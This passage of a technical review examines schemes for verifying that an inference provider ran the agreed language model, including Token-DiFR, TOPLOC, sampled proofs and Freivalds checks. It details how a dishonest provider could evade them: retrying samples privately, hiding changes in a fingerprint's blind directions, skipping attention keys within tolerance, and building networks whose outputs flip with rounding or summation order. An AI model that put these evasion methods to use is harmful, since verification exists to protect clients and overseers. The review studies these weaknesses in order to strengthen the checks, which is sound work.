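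At a near-tie between tokens, TAO's local check protects honest and dishonest providers alike. For a long answer, the parties first search for the earliest step at which they disagree, then for the operator responsible. The operator that picks the highest score takes the provider's scores as its agreed input, and picking the highest of those involves no rounding. An honest provider therefore passes, as does one that has nudged the scores within the thresholds. An honest challenger is at risk because its run may have picked the other token and then produced completely different text, which gives it reason to open a dispute even though no operator is at fault.

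### Do tie-break rules help?

Yao and colleagues do not report testing the tie-break rules they propose, and honest runs can still disagree under the alphabetical one. Suppose the rule picks the alphabetically first token whenever the top two scores are within 0.1 of each other. For the tokens "apple" and "pear", it picks "apple" unless "pear" leads by more than 0.1. If "pear" leads by 0.0999 in one honest run and by 0.1001 in another, the two runs choose different tokens. The rule moves the point of disagreement from a lead of 0 to a lead of 0.1, where a provider who can shift the gap by 2t can exploit it just as easily.

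Any fixed rule that depends only on the scores has the same problem. As the scores change gradually from clearly favoring one token to clearly favoring the other, the choice has to switch at some point, and honest runs on either side of that point will disagree. Rounding the scores before comparing them doesn't help, because two nearly equal scores can round to different values.

A rule based on a hash of public data also stops the provider from choosing freely between two tokens well inside the range, but the provider may still be able to change the result by pushing scores across the edge of the range. If it knows the hash before it runs the model, it knows which token the rule would select and whether it would benefit from pushing the scores across.

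A tie-break rule settles exact ties, which are common at low precision. BF16 scores between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so the two leading tokens can easily have the same stored score. Without an agreed rule, one software library might pick the first and another the last.

A verifier can accept honest near-ties without such a rule by following the provider's text, as Karvonen and colleagues do. It recomputes the scores after each token the provider chose and accepts the next token if its score is within the tolerance of the best one. This also lets a dishonest provider choose freely between near-tied tokens. Ten two-way choices would give it about 1,000 acceptable answers to pick from. The verifier can record how often a provider takes the lower-scoring token, which could reveal regular steering, but a single steered choice looks the same as ordinary rounding.

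## Which cheaper computations can pass as honest?

A provider that only wants to save money runs a cheaper calculation and accepts whatever text comes out. It does not choose its errors to fit a tolerance, so it is easier to catch than a provider that tampers on purpose, but only if the shortcut produces errors larger than rounding error at the points the verifier checks.

### How large an error each shortcut leaves

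Song tried several shortcuts on the small language model Qwen3-0.6B and compared the errors with the bounds that FlashProve-Next derives from declared rounding rules. The simulated provider generated 48 tokens for each of six prompts with a calculation that took less compute, then reported its intermediate values as if they came from the committed model.

| Shortcut | Computation saved | Median error of failing steps, as a multiple of the bound | Share of cost that failed |
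|---|---|---|---|
| A different, smaller model | 21% | 1,380–41,962 | 82% |
| Weights in 4 bits | not given | 293–2,126 | 68% |
| Weights in 8 bits | not given | 55–312 | 68% |
| Simplified (low-rank) weight matrices | 43% | 806–23,141 | 68% |
| Every other layer skipped | 38% | 51–252 | 23% |
| Attention limited to a window of 16 tokens | 8–41% | 13,630 | 8% |

All of these errors are far larger than rounding error. In this test, the rounding error in an honest matrix product comes mainly from storing the result in BF16, which changes it by at most 0.4%. Storing a weight in the 8-bit format can change the weight by up to 6%, and the effect on the result is even larger where large terms cancel. Every quantized matrix product failed its check, and these products make up 68% of the model's computation.

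A bound ten times wider would still catch the typical failing step in every row, but one 40 times wider, the upper end of Song's estimate for kernels with BF16 partial sums, would leave little margin against 8-bit weights.

The points at which the verifier checks the computation matter as much as the width of the error bound. When Song compared values only at the boundaries between layers, 8-bit weights failed the check on 3.3% of the compute and the shortened attention window failed on none of it. Both shortcuts are easy to detect when the verifier checks individual operators, because other calculations have not yet masked the error.

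Song's original count of bad work missed the zero-input trick described earlier. A provider that used it to skip every other layer saved the same 38%, but only 0.011% of the computation failed. Song now traces each unit of work back through up to three earlier stages and counts it as bad if any of them failed. Under this rule, the bad share is 98.7% in his table but 38% in his text. The lower figure is below the system's default threshold of 50% and so outside its formal guarantee.

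These measurements come from one small model in a single-author preprint, and the 8-bit arithmetic was simulated. Song did not test more refined quantization methods, a quantized attention cache, or mixture-of-experts models retrained to use fewer experts. His results on expert routing suggest that the retrained models need their own test. When he swapped one expert for another on single tokens, the check caught 11.5% of the swaps in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 38% in gpt-oss-20b. He attributes the misses to exact ties between experts' scores, where either choice is valid.

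### Detecting a cheaper model from its tokens

A verifier who sees only the text has less to go on, because a cheaper model often picks the same token as the original. Token-DiFR, the method of Karvonen and colleagues that scores a provider's tokens against a trusted copy of the model, gets more out of the text by fixing the random choices in advance. Language models commonly sample by giving each possible token i a random number g_i, drawn from a seed, and choosing the token with the highest total

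z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i,

where ℓ_i is the model's score for the token and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. A verifier with the same seed draws the same random numbers. It runs the trusted model over the provider's text, computes the totals and scores each token by how far its total falls below the highest one.

Suppose the verifier's highest total is 9.2, for "river". If the provider also chose "river", the token scores 0. If it chose "lake", with a total of 9.1, the token scores 0.1, which rounding could explain. A token with a total of 4 scores 5.2, which is much harder to explain by rounding. The verifier caps very large scores and averages the scores over many tokens.

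Karvonen and colleagues report results as AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from a deviating provider scores higher than an honest batch. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table shows their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models. The figures in parentheses cover only thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest batches, and 0.5 is still chance.

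| Tokens in a batch | 4-bit weights | 8-bit attention cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 (0.792) | 0.832 (0.537) | 0.528 (0.499) |
| 300 | 0.999 (0.977) | 0.922 (0.587) | 0.556 (0.498) |
| 1,000 | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.979 (0.718) | 0.624 (0.498) |
| 3,000 | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.998 (0.930) | 0.702 (0.498) |
| 10,000 | 1.000 (1.000) | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.769 (0.498) |

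The paper's main claim, that its method detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, refers to the first figure in each pair. A verifier who must keep false accusations below 1% needs more text, up to about 1,000 tokens for 4-bit weights and several thousand for an 8-bit cache. Under the same limit, the small change in temperature stays undetected even with 10,000 tokens, but it saves the provider no computation. Karvonen and colleagues also report that the method detects models quantized to 8 bits within a few thousand tokens.

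The method needs this much text because most tokens provide no evidence. Even with 4-bit weights, 92–93% of tokens matched the verifier's choice, compared with at least 97% in the honest runs included in the main results. Activation fingerprints provide evidence at every token, and Karvonen and colleagues used them to detect 4-bit weights from just two tokens.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest and dishonest scores also overlap. Before capping, honest runs on A100 GPUs averaged 0.02, the same as runs with an 8-bit cache, and their rare large scores were higher. The 8-bit cache more often produced tokens that the verifier's sampling settings rule out entirely (0.40% of tokens, against 0.11% in honest runs), which helps to separate the two. Capping also helps, because it reduces the weight of the honest outliers. Karvonen and colleagues found that a well-chosen cap can cut the number of tokens needed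 by a factor of more than five, so the method's sensitivity depends partly on calibration.

The method was also tried on five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, with random sampling switched off and about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's score fell between those of the reference runs with full BF16 and with an 8-bit cache, and Silicon Flow's was close to the 8-bit reference, which matches what each advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference. A high score therefore shows only that a service differs from the reference.

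Token-DiFR requires the verifier to have the weights. VeriLLM does too, since Song describes its verifiers as putting down a deposit and re-running the model. Any such system can catch quantization only if the resulting error exceeds the differences it tolerates between honest verifiers.

### Unverified draft tokens

Many providers use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This can make generation two to three times faster without changing the distribution of the output. A dishonest provider can skip the check and send the draft tokens.

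Karvonen and colleagues did not test this case. They sketch a method in which the provider records, for each token, whether the large model accepted the draft token, replaced it or added one of its own. The verifier then runs both the draft model and the large model and computes how likely each token was, given that record.

In their closest experiment, a simulated bug replaced the normally chosen token 1% of the time with a random one from the model's top candidates. The standard average easily detected this on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average failed to detect the bug when it picked between the top two candidates, but a score that counted only the largest deviations detected it with 10,000 tokens. Occasional unverified draft tokens might behave similarly, because a good draft model usually proposes plausible tokens.

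FlashProve-Next treats an unverified draft token like any other token and checks it against the committed sampling rule. A provider could also write the whole answer with a small model, then run the large model over the finished text to produce valid intermediate values. In Song's scheme, every token the large model would not have chosen counts as bad. If no tokens are bad, the provider has in effect done honest speculative decoding.

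### A provider that adapts to the score

Karvonen and colleagues tested one provider that adapts to the check. The provider targets cross-entropy, a simpler score that measures how improbable the provider's tokens are under the reference model. Quantization tends to raise cross-entropy, and a lower temperature brings it back down. Lowering the temperature to 0.89 for 4-bit weights and 0.96 for an 8-bit cache reduced detection by cross-entropy to near chance.

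The same adjustment did not evade detection by Token-DiFR. On Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights, the average score rose from 0.04 to 0.05. A provider can easily match an average improbability because many different texts share it, but a fixed seed leaves few acceptable tokens at each step.

The experiment does not show what happens when a provider adapts to Token-DiFR's score. Such a provider could use the smaller model only where it is likely to agree with the original. But the original model needs an internal record of all the earlier text before it can choose the next token, so the provider would still have to run it over everything the smaller model wrote, which would eliminate much of the saving.

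Mixing honest answers with cheaper ones is a more realistic threat. If a provider serves one request in ten from a 4-bit model, its average score shifts only a tenth as much, and the verifier needs roughly 100 times as many tokens to detect the shift. That would be up to about 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000, which is affordable at the few dollars per million tokens that Karvonen and colleagues mention.

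Scoring more text does not help detect mixing if honest providers' average scores differ by more than mixing changes a provider's average. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4-bit runs averaged 0.05 before capping, and honest runs on the reference H200 GPU averaged close to zero. A provider on an H200 that used the 4-bit model for a tenth of its traffic would average about 0.005, well below the 0.02 of an honest provider on an A100. This estimate does not account for capping, so it is a reason to test mixing, not a measured attack. Scoring each long answer separately would reduce the problem, because the 4-bit answers would no longer be averaged with the honest ones.

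### Sampling the work

FlashProve-Next, which can check closed models, randomly samples the work from three pools: computation on the prompt, computation on the generated tokens, and the choice of each token. The chance of sampling a computation is proportional to the amount of compute it takes under a published commitment, so the provider cannot hide bad work by declaring that it takes little compute.

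The two computation pools are separate because, in a single pool, a long prompt could hide incorrect computation in the answer. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500, generation is about 5% of the computation. A provider could use a small model for the entire answer, and 95% of the single pool would still be correct.

If a share s of a pool is bad, k independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − s)^k. The default threshold is one half for both bad computation and bad tokens. At that threshold, allowing for 2^64 retries, as Song does, would require at least 104 samples per pool. He uses 105 because he reserves half of the permitted failure probability for failures elsewhere in the proof. Without retries, 41 samples per pool would be enough.

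Song writes that the system accepts bad work below the thresholds with probability 1. The guarantee permits this, but it isn't the rate at which such proofs pass, because the provider still fails any attempt whose sample contains even one bad item. The table assumes that the bad work is in a single pool.

| Bad share of the pool | Chance that one attempt passes | Average number of attempts needed |
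|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35% | 3 |
| 5% | 0.46% | about 220 |
| 10% | 0.0016% | about 64,000 |
| 25% | 8 × 10^-14 | about 10^13 |
| 49% | 2 × 10^-31 | about 5 × 10^30 |

At 10% bad cost, one attempt passes with probability 0.9^105, or about 1.6 in 100,000. These odds would strongly deter a provider limited to one attempt, but in the default mode the provider can redraw the sample privately without repeating the inference. Each attempt should take little more than a few hash calculations, so the provider could easily make the 64,000 or so needed on average to pass. Song notes that in SLP, a related sampled proof system, a provider can find a favorable sample in 12.5 milliseconds.

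Spreading the same share of bad work over all three pools makes passing much harder. With 10% of the work in each pool bad, a provider needs about 2.6 × 10^14 attempts on average, which would take about three days at a billion attempts a second. A provider that used all 2^64 attempts on one pool could expect to pass with about a third of that pool bad. Cheating is therefore practical when the bad share is well below the threshold, but becomes infeasible before the share reaches it.

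The bad share is larger than the share of computation the provider skips, because later work that depends on a skipped step also counts as bad. If a provider quantizes every matrix product, Song's accounting rule counts 100% of the work as bad, far above the threshold. A provider that mixes two models within one answer also has to keep both in memory.

The lighter mode makes private retries harder, because the provider must publish its commitment before the client or an auditor supplies the external seed. It takes 51 samples from each pool, so if 10% of the computation in one pool is bad, the provider passes about once in 216 attempts. A provider that refuses to continue after seeing the seed reveals that something is wrong.

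Proving an answer also takes much longer than generating it, about 103 times as long for a short answer from Qwen3-0.6B in the lighter mode. Song therefore proposes to prove at most 1% of answers, chosen at random after the provider has committed to all of them. An answer computed with a shortcut passes if nobody selects it, however large its errors. If auditors select 1% of answers, a provider that sends 300 such answers has about a 95% chance of having at least one selected. How much this matters to the provider depends on the penalty.

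### Savings inside the tolerance

Some shortcuts produce no bad steps, so a verifier that checks a sample of steps won't find one. In the attention operation, a language model compares the current token with a stored key for each earlier token, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and averages the stored values with those weights. In a long text, most keys get very little weight. A provider that skips those keys saves work and may change the result by less than rounding would.

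Let o be the full result, δ the total weight of the ignored keys, and v the weighted average of their values. After the remaining weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the result changes by

δ(o − v)/(1 − δ).

If δ is 0.2% and the difference between v and o is about as large as o, the result changes by about 0.2%. Storing an honest result in BF16 can change it by 0.4%, so a bound loose enough to accept every honest run can also accept this reduced computation.

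Song measured how much a provider could save this way with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. He used two long documents, Newton's *Opticks* and source code from Python's standard library. At each of 16 positions near the end, an idealized provider, which already knew every weight, dropped the smallest ones as long as the change stayed within half the error bound.

| Length of text | Attention's share of all computation | Saving when the verifier sees only the result | Saving when it also sees the log-sum-exp |
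|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 25% | 12–15% | 6–8% |
| 16,384 tokens | 57% | 34–40% | 19–24% |
| 32,768 tokens | 73% | 52–55% | 33–37% |

The log-sum-exp is the logarithm of the total that softmax divides by. Ignoring keys with total weight δ lowers it by about δ, even if their values average close to o and the result barely changes. Common attention software already calculates the log-sum-exp, so recording it takes little extra work. Recording it reduces the possible saving in computation by roughly a third to a half.

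These are upper bounds, because a real provider would have to find the unimportant keys without first doing much of the work it wants to avoid. Song did not measure how well a practical method could predict those keys, and he did not count keys dropped while the model reads the prompt, which could add to the saving. The figures still miss his target of keeping savings within the tolerance to at most 10%. When only the result is observed, the idealized provider saves more than 10% at 4,096 tokens. At 32,768 tokens it saves more than half of all computation with no step counting as bad.

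Song's guarantee does not cover this saving. He has the verifier check the log-sum-exp by default, proposes an optional mode with more precise attention, and requires each provider to publish the possible saving at each text length. This shortcut harms the client less than a hidden smaller model would, because each attention result stays within the error bound. But the client still pays for the work the provider skipped, and the small changes can add up over many layers.

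The guarantee also excludes manipulations tailored to the proof system's checks. Song estimates that one of them could skip most of the computation on a long prompt, but did not measure its effect on answer quality. The guarantee does not cover false results from outside tools or a model that shortens its own reasoning, either.

### Soundness against other models

A protocol can need much less computation if it aims only to detect that a provider ran a different model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this goal *other-model soundness*. In its protocol, the provider commits to every intermediate value of the network. The verifier picks a random output value and checks that it follows from the values and weights feeding into it. The verifier then picks one of those values at random, checks it the same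 way, and continues back to the original input.

The verifier needs to follow a path because two models often differ noticeably only in their later layers. If it checked one random value, it might pick an early-layer value that fits both models. The path always includes the output and ends at an input that the provider cannot change.

In experiments with the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama-2-7B, Anchuri and colleagues found that the test detected every substituted model that behaved very differently from the original. The verifier does not need to know which other model the provider used. Generating a proof takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for full cryptographic proofs.

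Ordinary soundness covers every strategy a provider might use, including making up intermediate values. Other-model soundness covers only a provider that runs another model that behaves very differently from the agreed one. Anchuri and colleagues themselves call it a relatively limited notion of security. They also tried to forge intermediate values directly, for example by gradient descent, and failed, but this doesn't rule out attacks by other methods.

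The two notions differ when, for example, a provider runs the correct model but changes one of the 4,096 values in a layer, then correctly computes everything that follows from the changed value. That value is the only one in the record that is inconsistent with its inputs. In a fully connected network, a random path has about a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through it, so checking 1,000 random paths would find it only about 22% of the time.

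A provider that does this saves nothing, so the gap mainly concerns tampering. The guarantee also applies only if the other model behaves very differently, and this limit is more useful to a provider that wants to save money. Cai and colleagues could not distinguish models from their 8-bit versions by the text they produced, so the guarantee probably does not cover 8-bit quantization.

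## Can tampering hide in what the verifier does not measure?

An activation fingerprint is a short summary of the thousands of internal numbers that a language model produces for every token. The provider's and verifier's fingerprints can therefore be close even when the numbers behind them are far apart.

### The blind directions of a summary

If a summary keeps only the sum of two numbers, then (3, 5) and (103, −95) both give 8, and the reported error is zero.

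The same thing happens at full scale. Llama 3.1 8B ends its calculation for each token with a vector of 4,096 numbers, the last hidden state, from which it scores every possible next token. Suppose the provider multiplies this vector h by an agreed matrix P with 32 rows and sends the 32 results. If the provider has added a change δ to the vector, the summary is

P(h + δ) = Ph + Pδ.

The verifier cannot detect a change δ if Pδ = 0. This condition is 32 equations in 4,096 unknowns, so at least 4,064 independent directions satisfy it, and the provider can make changes of any size along them. Because the summary only has to match within a tolerance, the verifier also accepts small changes in the remaining directions.

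The summary rarely hides accidental errors. If P is a random matrix with perpendicular rows of length 1, a change independent of P typically keeps about 9% of its length in the summary (the square root of 32/4,096). Rounding noise shrinks by about the same factor, so the verifier can still distinguish the errors caused by a cheaper model from those caused by rounding.

A provider that knows P can choose a change to the hidden state that P does not measure. The gap between two tokens' scores depends on a single direction in the hidden state, and a random P typically captures only a small part of that direction. The best such change therefore moves the gap about 99.6% as far as the best unrestricted change of the same length. The provider could switch the chosen token and still report a perfect fingerprint, unless a separate check such as Token-DiFR covers the choice of tokens.

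### TOPLOC records the largest values

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the last hidden state by its 128 largest values, once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest because rounding disturbs small values more, especially where large terms have canceled.

Storing each value with its position would take six bytes. The provider instead finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and sends its coefficients at two bytes each. The arithmetic uses whole-number remainders, so the encoding adds no rounding error. Including the divisor, the record takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token, compared with 8,192 for the full vector.

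To check an answer, the verifier runs the agreed model over the finished text, finds its own 128 largest values and reads the provider's value at each of those positions from the polynomial. A BF16 number has an exponent, which sets the power of two, and a fraction with 128 possible steps. The verifier rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also rejects the record if, among the values whose exponents match, the fractions differ by a mean of more than 10 steps or a median of more than 8.

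These limits allow some tampering even within the recorded values. Up to 38 of them can be wrong by any amount, and a difference of 10 steps changes a number by 4–8%. The record contains nothing about the sizes of the other 3,968 values.

In the tests by Ong and colleagues, every honest run passed and every altered run failed. Across GPU types, GPU counts and attention software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents out of 128. When the provider used a different model, at least 125 were mismatched. Three kinds of hidden instruction produced at least 95, 74 and 67 mismatches, with the lowest figure coming from a very short instruction to praise tacos. A verifier that used 32-bit arithmetic also rejected every BF16 run. The team set the thresholds after studying some of these runs, which partly explains the perfect score.

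No adversary in these tests adapted to the encoding. Each altered run did a different calculation and reported the results. Ong and colleagues consider a provider that uses a smaller model to imitate the last layer. They argue that a model able to do this reliably would be as good as the original, although an under-trained large model might be easier to imitate. That argument is reasonable for the whole vector, but to match the fingerprint a provider only has to imitate 128 values within fairly wide limits.

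They also expect small prompt changes and light retraining to be much harder to detect than the changes they tested. Their early experiments found only a small margin between 8-bit inference and honest BF16 runs, and that margin may be reliable only when both sides use the same hardware configuration and attention software.

### Random projections with a shared seed

Activation-DiFR, the fingerprint that Karvonen and colleagues propose, uses a random projection like P. The provider and the verifier generate the same matrix from a shared seed, and the verifier measures the straight-line distance between the two summaries. The method relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which random projections approximately preserve distances between points.

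Activation-DiFR needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest runs vary more, it needed about four tokens to detect 4-bit weights and up to 16–20 to detect an 8-bit attention cache. When the provider used A100 GPUs and the verifier an H200, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token to detect that cache with an AUC of 0.999, and TOPLOC needed 32. When both sides used an H200, the figures were 0.28 and 0.56 bytes.

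The lemma applies to differences that do not depend on the random matrix. Quantization errors meet this condition because a quantized model makes the same errors whatever the seed. A provider that wants to tamper also has the seed, so it can predict the matrix and work out the blind directions before it reports anything. The experiments did not include a provider that used the seed this way.

Karvonen and colleagues defend activation fingerprints mainly on economic grounds, since a provider that wrote its answer with a degraded model would still have to run the correct model over that answer to produce the fingerprints. But they also note that a model often processes finished text three to five times faster than it generates text one token at a time. Producing the fingerprints might therefore take only a fifth to a third of the time the correct model would have needed to write the answer,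 although the provider would need memory for both models.

### Attackers who preserve the fingerprint

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first circulated in February, simulates attackers trying to evade a last-layer fingerprint while tampering with prompts, outputs, weights or internal values. The attackers looked for changes that would alter the answer, in some cases its meaning, but leave the largest values of the last hidden state nearly the same.

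Tampering can hide from a fingerprint that records only the largest values, because the fingerprint has to tolerate rounding. If no value moves by more than ε, and the smallest recorded value exceeds the largest unrecorded one by more than 2ε, then the same positions stay in the record and each recorded value moves by at most ε. This stability lets honest hardware pass, but it also lets through a deliberate change that is small at the last layer, even if the change was large where the attacker introduced it.

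In Baser and colleagues' proposed scheme, the provider commits to the hidden state after every block of the network. The verifier then selects layers and individual values, and the provider reveals those values with short proofs that they match the commitment. The verifier, which needs no GPU, recomputes each selected value from its committed inputs and the model's weights, and accepts the provider's value if the two match within a tolerance.

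The study compares the scheme with four others on LLaMA 2 13B: zkLLM, which proves the whole computation cryptographically; SVIP, which trains an extra model to recognize tampering; TOPLOC; and a direct comparison of the complete last-layer activations.

| Method | Attacks detected | GPU memory the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 100% | none |
| TensorCommitments | 96.02% | none |
| TOPLOC | 82.59% | 71 GB |
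| SVIP | 67% | 1.4 GB |
| Complete last-layer activations | 0% | 25 GB |

TensorCommitments and TOPLOC performed about equally well against the attacks from TOPLOC's own evaluation. TensorCommitments detected 12% more of the attacks that added noise to the network and 48% more of those that tampered with prompts. In a separate test of cost-cutting, it caught 90% of runs with 4-bit weights, compared with 62% for TOPLOC, and 99% of runs with skipped layers, compared with 97%.

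These figures are the team's own, and the 0% detection rate for comparing complete activations is hard to believe. The complete activations include every value in TOPLOC's fingerprint, so a sensible comparison of them should catch at least as many attacks as TOPLOC does. Baser and colleagues themselves describe this baseline as a high-accuracy upper bound. Ong and colleagues also list 0% for it, but as an error rate, so the entry may be a mix-up. The table also gives no false alarm rate, which readers need to interpret the detection rates because a stricter threshold would raise both.

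Part of TOPLOC's deficit may come from its thresholds, which Baser and colleagues criticize as fixed and tuned to TOPLOC's own attacks. When Karvonen and colleagues fitted new thresholds to the same kind of fingerprint, it detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from a few tokens. The study is therefore good evidence that an adversary can target what a last-layer fingerprint leaves out, but weaker evidence of how much checking the other layers improves detection.

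### Why the challenge should come after the commitment

Wang's warning about predictable layer checks also applies here. Baser and colleagues measured the effect of predictability with simulated providers that knew how the verifier selected layers. The verifier checked either a fixed set of layers, chosen because tampering there should affect the output most, or layers drawn at random after the provider had committed.

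With the fixed set, every deviation escaped detection, but only 3.98% of attacks both escaped and changed the output. With random selection, 19.82% escaped and 10.62% also changed the output. When a fair coin toss decided between the two policies, 35.12% escaped and 5.38% also changed the output.

In these tests, random selection caught far more deviations but missed more of the harmful ones, because some of its checks went to layers that matter less. The low figure for the fixed set depends on which attacks the team tried. A provider that knows nobody will check certain layers can keep searching them for a change that works. Under random selection, any layer the verifier has the resources to check might be checked.

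Even if the challenge is random, a provider that has not committed to its values beforehand can wait for the challenge and satisfy it by computing only the part that the verifier asks about. Requiring the provider to commit first prevents this. The guarantee still does not cover deviations within the tolerance, and Baser and colleagues state that the scheme does not prove the whole inference correct.

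Activation-DiFR could use the same order, with the provider committing to its full hidden states before it learns the seed. The provider then could not design a change to lie in the blind directions. The verifier would also need evidence that the summary came from the committed vector. The simplest option is to request the whole vector, which has no blind directions, at a few randomly chosen tokens. Each vector takes 8,192 bytes for Llama 3.1 8B.

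### A randomized test with a tolerance

A verifier that checks a matrix product with a random summary can calculate the chance of missing an error. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, a June 2026 preprint by Chen, Zeng and colleagues, describes a system in which a trusted processor uses such a test to check the work of an untrusted GPU. The GPU returns C as the product of A and B. To avoid repeating the multiplication, the processor draws a random vector w and compares Cw with A(Bw), which only requires multiplying matrices by vectors. Rusins Freivalds published the original version of this test in 1977.

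To allow for rounding, the processor accepts any difference up to a tolerance e. It draws the entries of w from the standard normal distribution. If one row of C is off by a vector δ of length s, the test sees the product δ·w, a normally distributed number with mean zero and standard deviation s. The chance that this falls within the tolerance for t independent vectors is

(2Φ(e/s) − 1)^t,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. If several rows are wrong, s is the length of the largest error and the formula is an upper limit.

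Each vector w still measures the error in only one direction and misses any error perpendicular to it. But w is hidden from the GPU, so tampering there can avoid that direction only by luck. If the error is ten times the tolerance, e/s is 0.1 and a single vector misses it about 8% of the time. The probability that eight vectors all miss it is about 1.6 × 10^-9. The table shows how quickly the chance of a miss rises as the error gets smaller.

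| Length of the error | Missed by one vector | Missed by all eight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the tolerance | 8.0% | 1.6 × 10^-9 |
| 2 times | 38% | 0.05% |
| Equal to the tolerance | 68% | 4.7% |
| Half the tolerance | 95% | 69% |

The first row is reassuring only if smaller errors do no harm. Chen and colleagues set the tolerance at twice the largest difference they saw in honest runs, so an error ten times the tolerance is 20 times that difference. Much smaller errors have a real chance of passing.

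The formula also assumes that the error is independent of w. Attention results commonly have 128 entries per row, so an attacker who controlled the GPU and knew all eight vectors could choose an error from at least 120 independent directions that the checks would always miss. Chen and colleagues rely on the trusted processor to keep the vectors secret. Their threat model excludes side channels (leaks through timing, memory access and similar traces), although they note that such leaks can expose the secrets used for verification.

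Their system draws the vectors in advance and reuses them while the model generates text. Reuse saves work because the processor can extend its earlier calculation by one entry for each new token. For a single result, a vector kept secret from the GPU catches errors as reliably as one drawn after the GPU returns its result. Over many results, each accept or reject decision visible to the GPU may leak information about the vectors. An error that passed once would probably pass again at later steps, because its product with each vector would be the same. The figure of 1.6 × 10^-9 therefore covers one attempt, and the processor should draw new vectors after any rejection.

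The exponentials in attention need a different test because the matrix shortcut does not apply to them. The processor gives each exponential a secret whole-number weight between 1 and N, adds up the weighted logarithms and compares the total with the matching weighted sum of the original scores. Chen and colleagues prove that errors in two or more exponentials cancel exactly with probability at most 1/N. But a dishonest GPU passes the test if the errors cancel to within the tolerance, which can be more likely. The proof classes such cases as ordinary rounding rather than attacks.

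In experiments on Qwen3-14B, the two tests rejected every corrupted result and no honest ones, with 1,000 trials per test in each phase of inference. Each corruption changed randomly chosen entries by 1%, or by 0.01 if the entry was smaller than 1. Checking a matrix product for a 6,000-token prompt took 0.036 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds to recompute it on the trusted processor. The experiments did not test an adversary that tried to stay just within the tolerance.

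Chen and colleagues also checked whether the tolerated differences affect the output. In four models, the most likely token always matched that of a standard run, and no score moved by more than 0.0031. But these were honest runs, whose errors were well within the tolerance. A GPU that used the full tolerance in every attention head could move the scores further.

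## Can a model be built to misuse correct rounding?

Most of the attacks described so far require the provider to report something false. But a provider can compute honestly and still deliver a manipulated answer if the model's author chose weights that make the answer depend on how a machine rounds. Two honest machines that round differently then give different answers, even though the weights match the commitment and every operator stays within its error bound.

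### How the order of addition can decide an answer

A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, so just above 2^53 (about 9 × 10^15) neighboring numbers are 2 apart. The sum 2^53 + 1 falls exactly halfway between two of them, and the usual rule for ties rounds it down to 2^53. A machine therefore gets

(2^53 + 1) + 1 = 2^53, but (1 + 1) + 2^53 = 2^53 + 2.

If both machines then subtract 2^53, the first gets 0 and the second gets 2, although both followed the rounding rules. The magnitudes of the terms in the full sum add up to about 2^54, so the worst-case bound is about 6, and a check that uses this bound accepts both results.

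Later layers can use this difference to change the model's decision. Suppose an image classifier gives "cat" a score of 5 and "dog" a score of 4, and its author has added the result of this sum to the score for "dog". The classifier then outputs "cat" on the first machine and "dog" on the second. If a difference of 2 is too small to change the output, the author can multiply it by a larger weight. Zamir's rewritten network, described earlier, needed a provider to report a false value in a channel that should have been zero, whereas here ordinary rounding produces the value.

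### Robustness verifiers that ignore rounding

Research on this problem has mostly concerned robustness verifiers, programs that try to prove that no small change to an input can alter a network's answer. They examine a model and do not establish who performed which computation. Most of them analyze the network as if it used exact arithmetic, although it will run in floating point.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this gap can produce false guarantees. They first attacked MIPVerify, a *complete* verifier, which should either prove a claim or find a counterexample. They darkened an image until MIPVerify only just certified it, found the permitted change that came closest to altering the network's answer, and then added tiny random changes. Across 64 images and five ways of computing the network in PyTorch, they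 found a false certificate in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm that had the largest rounding errors of the five, accounted for 32 of the 82.

An *incomplete* verifier saves computation by overestimating how far the output can move, and the overestimate can cover some rounding error. CROWN, a verifier of this kind, certified none of the darkened images in the set of handwritten digits. Jia and Rinard then let the adversary choose the network as well, and built one with a neuron that stays just below its activation threshold in CROWN's analysis. CROWN merges consecutive layers before analyzing them, so it rounds differently from the running network. All five implementations misclassified inputs that CROWN had certified.

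Jia and Rinard reject leaving a small safety margin, such as certifying changes of up to 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because an adversary who designs the network can scale up the effect of rounding. They suggest quantization as one sound alternative. If all activations are multiples of s and all weights are multiples of t, every exact sum of products is a multiple of st. As long as the implementation's error is below st/2, rounding to the nearest multiple of st recovers the exact sum on every machine.

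### Networks that react to precision or summation order

Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently in different computing environments on almost every input. They took a small handwritten-digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy and added a neuron that sums fixed numbers. One version of the neuron computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Later layers use the result to switch between normal and altered behavior. The altered behavior reduced accuracy to 0.11%.

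Three other versions react to the order of addition. The team ran them in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. They also ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the networks using 100 test images.

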